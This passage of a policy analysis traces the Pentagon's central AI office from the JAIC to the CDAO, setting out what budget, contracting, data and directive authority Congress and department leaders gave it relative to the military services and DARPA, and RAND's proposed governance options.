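| Stable staffing | DoD must provide at least ten full-time acquisition staff from its existing workforce |
| Assured long-term funding | Nothing |
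| Directive authority over the services | Nothing |
| Budget authority over the services | Nothing |

The new reporting line removed the chief information officer from the chain between the JAIC's director and the Deputy Secretary, who can give the services orders. In the Navy example, the director could now take the overlap straight to someone with the power to resolve it. But that power still belonged to the deputy, so the director depended on the deputy's interest in AI. The deputy would soon tire of a director who appealed over every $20 million program.

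Robert Work, vice chair of the National Security Commission on AI, said this change came from a recommendation by his commission, according to a transcript from Rev (2021). C4ISRNET's *House bill would elevate Pentagon's AI hub to the deputy secretary level* (2020) reported that a House subcommittee had included the change in a draft bill in June 2020.

Before it gained its own contracting authority, the JAIC usually relied on the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, or on the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into DoD. Jack Shanahan complained in May 2020 that the lack of this authority was slowing the JAIC down. Lindsey Sheppard of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told C4ISRNET that it can take years to set up a suitable contract arrangement. The House included the new authority in its bill, and the Senate,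 whose version had no such provision, accepted it with edits, according to Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*.

This authority was tightly limited. It let the director spend up to $75 million from existing funds but provided no new money. That ceiling was little more than a quarter of what DoD had requested for the JAIC in fiscal 2020. DoD could not use the authority until 30 days after the Secretary sent Congress a plan for it. The JAIC's new acquisition executive answered to the under secretary for acquisition on purchasing matters and could "negotiate" agreements with the services but not impose them.

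The data provision came closest to giving the JAIC power over the services. The regulations had to ensure that the director could "discover, access, share, and appropriately reuse" the services' data and models. This addressed the one gap that a smaller mandate would have left open. But Congress also called for agreements with each service on the use of data and models, which suggests that it expected some bargaining.

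On staffing, Congress mostly asked for information, such as what jobs service members moved to after leaving the JAIC and whether their time there had harmed their careers. Officers who expect such harm have good reason to avoid the center or leave it quickly.

None of these provisions allowed the director to redirect a service's AI money, halt one of its programs or reassign its people. The RAND team had proposed budget and workforce authority over the services as one of its two options. Congress instead told the Secretary to divide responsibility for AI among several officials, including two under secretaries, the JAIC's director and at least one official in each military department. It also allowed the Secretary to set up a steering committee on emerging technology, which could recommend changes to established programs. The committee's listed members included the chief information officer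 but not the JAIC's director.

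## Who should direct military AI, and how the center should work with the services and DARPA

The RAND team's first strategic recommendation, S-1, included the powers that Congress withheld from the JAIC in 2021. The team called on DoD to adopt governance structures that "align authorities and resources with the mission of scaling AI." It described two ways to do this and said others might also work.

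Option 1 was to strengthen the JAIC by giving it budget and workforce authority over the services and the power to give them orders. The team thought this would probably need support from Congress.

Option 2 relied on powers that the Deputy Secretary already had. The JAIC's director would chair a council with one AI leader from each service, and each service would create or strengthen a central body to coordinate its AI work and investments. Under both options, the director would get a hearing at least once a year before the Deputy's Management Action Group (DMAG), the senior forum that advises the Deputy Secretary on resources and management.

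Suppose again that the Navy wants to spend $20 million on ship-identification software that the Air Force is already paying for. With a stronger JAIC, the director could tell the Navy to join the Air Force's project and withhold the money if it refused. With a council, the dispute would go through several stages:

1. The Navy's central AI body spots the plan and reports it to the JAIC.
2. The Navy and Air Force representatives discuss the overlap on the council.
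3. If they cannot agree, the JAIC's director takes the case to the DMAG, where the service secretaries and chiefs have standing invitations.
4. The Deputy Secretary, who co-chairs the DMAG with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, decides and can order the Navy to comply.

This could be slow, because the director is sure of only one DMAG hearing a year, and the Navy may have spent much of the money by then. The council would have to settle most disputes, and there the director could persuade the services but not overrule them. The team still thought a council would help with coordination whichever structure DoD chose.

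The fallback was a JAIC limited to policy, standards and centers of excellence. The team thought DoD would probably need to centralize these functions anyway.

### How good is the case for centralizing?

The case for centralizing came mostly from companies. Interviewees said that where AI had transformed a company, its leaders had ordered the change, typically set up a core team to run it, and committed money for years. One interviewee said that centralizing at the outset had been key to their organization's success and that decentralizing too early would probably have hurt it. Tarraf and colleagues gave this one person's opinion a lot of weight, repeating it in their findings, their recommendations and an appendix. They also cited management research, including John Kotter's 1995 article on why corporate change efforts fail. That research supports having a mandate and broad backing from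 senior leaders, but it doesn't directly support giving a central office control of other people's budgets.

The company interviews also contain reasons for doubt. Some companies already had AI work scattered across their divisions when they created a central team. They wanted to organize their response, keep knowledge in one place, avoid duplication and attract AI specialists, and a team could do most of that without budget authority. Interviewees blamed failed AI efforts on a lack of vision, isolated pet projects, too little spending on infrastructure, and treating AI as a one-time project, but did not mention a weak central office. Nobody described a centralized fix for incompatible data.

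Unlike the JAIC, a company's core team could also count on a chief executive with power over every division. The nearest equivalent in DoD is the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary. The company evidence therefore supports the council option, which uses the Deputy Secretary's powers, at least as well as it supports giving the JAIC powers of its own.

The team conceded that DoD might be more like a conglomerate than a large company, because of the services' history of independence. It also conceded that a stronger JAIC would go against recent law. Until February 2018, a single under secretary had handled acquisition, technology and logistics for the whole department. Congress split the position in two and, as the team read it, deliberately weakened OSD's power to direct the services. The Obama administration had opposed the split because it feared "dysfunctional partitions" between research,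 purchasing and maintenance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Congress wanted a separate research office that would take more risks.

The evidence is good enough to justify a central AI office with steady support from senior leaders, but there is little evidence on whether that office needs authority over the services' money and staff. The RAND team was itself cautious, seeing "value in, if not strict necessity for," a central organization. It also expected the center to be temporary. Companies told the team that AI should eventually become part of every division's work, and the team thought DoD would need ten years or more to reach that point.

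### The services' task forces

A council needs members who can speak for their services and whose organizations can carry out what they agree to. In 2019 it was not clear that any of the services had such a person.

| Service | Who led its AI group | What the group did | Its powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | A brigadier general (one star) in Army Futures Command | Worked through a hub at Carnegie Mellon University, in a role apparently modeled on the JAIC's | Appeared limited |
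| Air Force | A captain, as co-leader, who was about to move on | Helped set up a research partnership with MIT; dealt with the JAIC and the Air Force's laboratory | Unclear |
| Navy | A rear admiral (two stars) who was also chief of naval research | Brought together experts to work on warfighting, training and corporate problems | Unclear |
| Marine Corps | A senior civilian under the deputy commandant for information | Looked for solutions to specific problems; developed good practice and policy | Unclear |

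If these leaders had formed the council, an Air Force captain would have sat beside an admiral five pay grades higher. The RAND team took the choice of a captain as a sign that the Air Force was not making a significant effort to centralize. But rank did not reliably indicate power. The Army's general had limited ability to direct AI projects across the Army, and being in Army Futures Command might have made it harder to work with the office responsible for business systems, where some of the enterprise AI would go. The Navy's admiral had two other jobs. The Marine Corps group apparently had no instructions to deal with the JAIC.

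Tarraf and colleagues describe the Navy task force's leader and work in their appendix, but in a footnote to the main text they say they had heard of plans for such a task force and could not confirm them.

The council option needed no new law, but it would have required the services to give their AI groups real power over the services' own programs, which they had shown little sign of wanting to do.

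### DARPA and the science of testing

DARPA is a defense agency outside OSD and the services, and in 2019 it reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. Tarraf and colleagues did not propose putting it under the JAIC. The budget and workforce authority in Option 1 covered "the military services," and the council in Option 2 had members only from the services.

DARPA was also a much bigger investor in AI research than the JAIC. In September 2018 it announced AI Next, a multiyear campaign worth more than $2 billion, partly to make AI more robust and explainable. DoD requested a total of $268 million for the JAIC for fiscal 2020.

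The team's second strategic recommendation, S-2, divided the work on testing AI systems (VVT&E). DARPA and the service laboratories would develop the underlying science. The JAIC would set guidelines, make good practice routine, and lead in coordinating the effort inside and outside DoD. It would work with the under secretaries for research and for acquisition, and with DoD's operational testers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would work on national standards. A supporting recommendation, T-5, would require every funded AI project to include money for VVT&E.

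This division made sense because DoD needed both a long research effort and something it could use immediately. In 16 interviews, technical experts had pointed to the lack of adequate testing methods. Nobody could predict which line of research would solve the problem, and DoD was already fielding AI. Testing was harder still because developers might have to retrain a system every few days or even hours, and two interviewees pointed out that testers would have to repeat their work each time.

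DoD later built some of the practical tools. In the CDAO's *Statement for the Record* (2023), the office's first chief, Craig Martell, described shared software for testing whether AI models are robust, can withstand attacks and produce outputs that people can understand and trust.

The 2026 AI strategy could weaken this work. In it, the Department of War ordered the removal of "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. It also told the under secretary for research and engineering, who supervises the department's developmental testing, to set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The board might only get rid of slow paperwork, but it could also let a system skip a test required only by department policy.

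### Coordination without control

Two other recommendations would have given the JAIC a role in DARPA's work but no power over it. Under T-3, the JAIC would review all of DoD's AI investments once or twice a year with the two under secretaries, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the services' representatives on the council. They would look for gaps, barriers and activities worth redirecting. Under T-4, the JAIC would hold a technical workshop just as often, where the leaders of AI projects could compare results and share lessons from failures.

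The review would have covered DARPA's programs, but the under secretary who oversees DARPA would have taken part, and the JAIC itself could not have redirected the money. The review's guiding principle might still have caused trouble for DARPA, because the team wanted DoD to invest so that AI reached wide use "at the earliest possible time horizon," and much of DARPA's research takes years to produce anything usable. Reviewers who applied this principle literally would have favored projects close to deployment, even though the team wanted DARPA to do the slow work on VVT&E.

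DoD's researchers mostly coordinated through personal contacts. Some thought this worked fairly well, while others said that groups didn't share information with each other. The researchers were generally open to more formal channels but warned that these would help only if participants benefited. They thought coordination would fail if leaders simply imposed it or centralized research decisions.

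The researchers had an interest in keeping their independence, as the JAIC did in gaining power, but their warning is still plausible. A laboratory that gets nothing from a review can comply by sending vague descriptions of its projects, and the JAIC would have had trouble noticing. The workshop is better suited to this problem because researchers might learn something useful there, but it would not stop two services from paying for the same thing if both wanted to continue.

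### From the JAIC to the CDAO

In February 2022 the Deputy Secretary created the CDAO by merging the JAIC with the office of DoD's chief data officer, the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists) and the office that ran Advana, a data and analytics platform. Its head reported directly to the Deputy Secretary.

According to the CDAO, its functions were to lead strategy and policy on data and AI, remove barriers to their use, build shared infrastructure, spread proven tools and send help in emergencies. It had its own contracting authority but did not control the services' budgets or staff. It placed technical teams in combatant commands and senior OSD offices to help them use their data, which fits the researchers' advice to offer people a benefit.

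This arrangement was closer to Option 2, the council, than to Option 1. The department had a department-wide CDAO Council, which Martell described as a way to improve data governance, and the Deputy Secretary still had the final say. But Option 2 also called for a strong AI body inside each service, while the CDAO relied mainly on the chief data officers in each command.

### One boss for the CDAO and DARPA

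In 2025 the CDAO, the JAIC's successor, moved under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth kept it there in a January 9, 2026, memo, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*. DARPA also reports to Michael, and neither organization controls the other. The CDAO provides AI and data infrastructure, while DARPA pursues breakthroughs. They also work together on Ender's Foundry, a project to build better combat simulations, according to Stanley, who heads the CDAO.

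Michael (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture*, defended the change by arguing that DARPA, the laboratories and other innovation offices had followed separate strategies and duplicated each other's work. Tarraf and colleagues had found similar gaps in communication. Michael did not say how much money the duplication had wasted.

By law, Michael can direct the secretaries of the military departments on matters within his responsibility, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The JAIC's director never had this power. Michael told a House subcommittee that he had "just got directive authority" in the fiscal 2026 defense act, according to Rev's May 2026 transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. The authority came too late for him to influence the services' 2027 budget requests, but he was reviewing all their technology spending for gaps and duplication.

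This is the closest DoD has come to Option 1. The RAND team doubted whether a stronger JAIC was realistic because power had shifted to the services, and Congress has since partly reversed that shift. But the authority belongs to the CDAO's boss and covers technology in general. It does not clearly allow him to withhold the services' money, and he has no general authority over their staff.

The House Armed Services Committee's proposals in its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would go a little further. The services and defense agencies would have to send Michael their research budgets before the comptroller saw them. He would certify whether each was adequate, and the Secretary would have to tell Congress about any that were not. A copy of the later House bill on the legislative tracking site Bill Sponsor still lists the provision, which seems meant to stop the services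 from cutting research too far. Finding a budget inadequate would embarrass a service but would not by itself change its funding.

The 2026 AI strategy did give the CDAO one power of its own, to order the release of any DoD data to cleared users with a valid purpose, subject to security rules. An office that refuses has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who can decide the matter or refer it to the Deputy Secretary. The CDAO therefore has the directive authority of Option 1 over data, with an appeal to the Deputy Secretary as in Option 2.

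Other parts of the new structure look more like the council. Hegseth abolished three innovation committees and created a CTO Action Group under Michael, the department's chief technology officer. The services' innovation leaders attend the group's quarterly reviews. Each service chief and combatant commander also had to name an AI integration lead to work with the CDAO. But the CDAO's chief does not chair the group, and the AI leads do not form a council.

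Michael must also review the strategy and portfolio of DARPA, the CDAO and four other innovation organizations every year. These reviews resemble T-3, but they examine each organization separately and leave out the services' own AI programs. His separate review of the services' technology spending could cover those programs if he repeats it.

The CDAO's chief no longer reports directly to the Deputy Secretary, but the leaders of the seven pace-setting projects must show the Deputy Secretary their progress every month, whereas RAND proposed a yearly DMAG hearing. Those monthly meetings are about the projects, however, and a dispute with the Navy would normally go through Michael first.

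Putting so much under one official also makes that official's conflicts of interest more important. When the CDAO came under Michael's control, he owned shares in xAI, an AI company with which the office had already signed a $200 million contract. He told the subcommittee that he had recused himself from all matters involving xAI until he sold the shares. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat, said he was satisfied with the answer.

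### Changes in late 2026

In October, Vincent (2026) reported in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* that the Defense Innovation Unit's new head would answer directly to Hegseth, according to one source. The January memo had put the unit under Michael's supervision, so the single chain of command may already be weakening. But the memo also preserved the unit's existing legal relationship with the Secretary, so the change may be smaller than it sounds.

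On November 13, DoD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." Stanley remained in charge, and DoD said existing programs and partnerships would continue without interruption.

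The new name gave the office no new legal powers, so it presumably still has authority over data but depends on Michael in most other disputes with the services. This is hard for outsiders to check. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website named only Stanley and his principal deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System or describe the office's current structure, and an anonymous source said several other senior posts were vacant.
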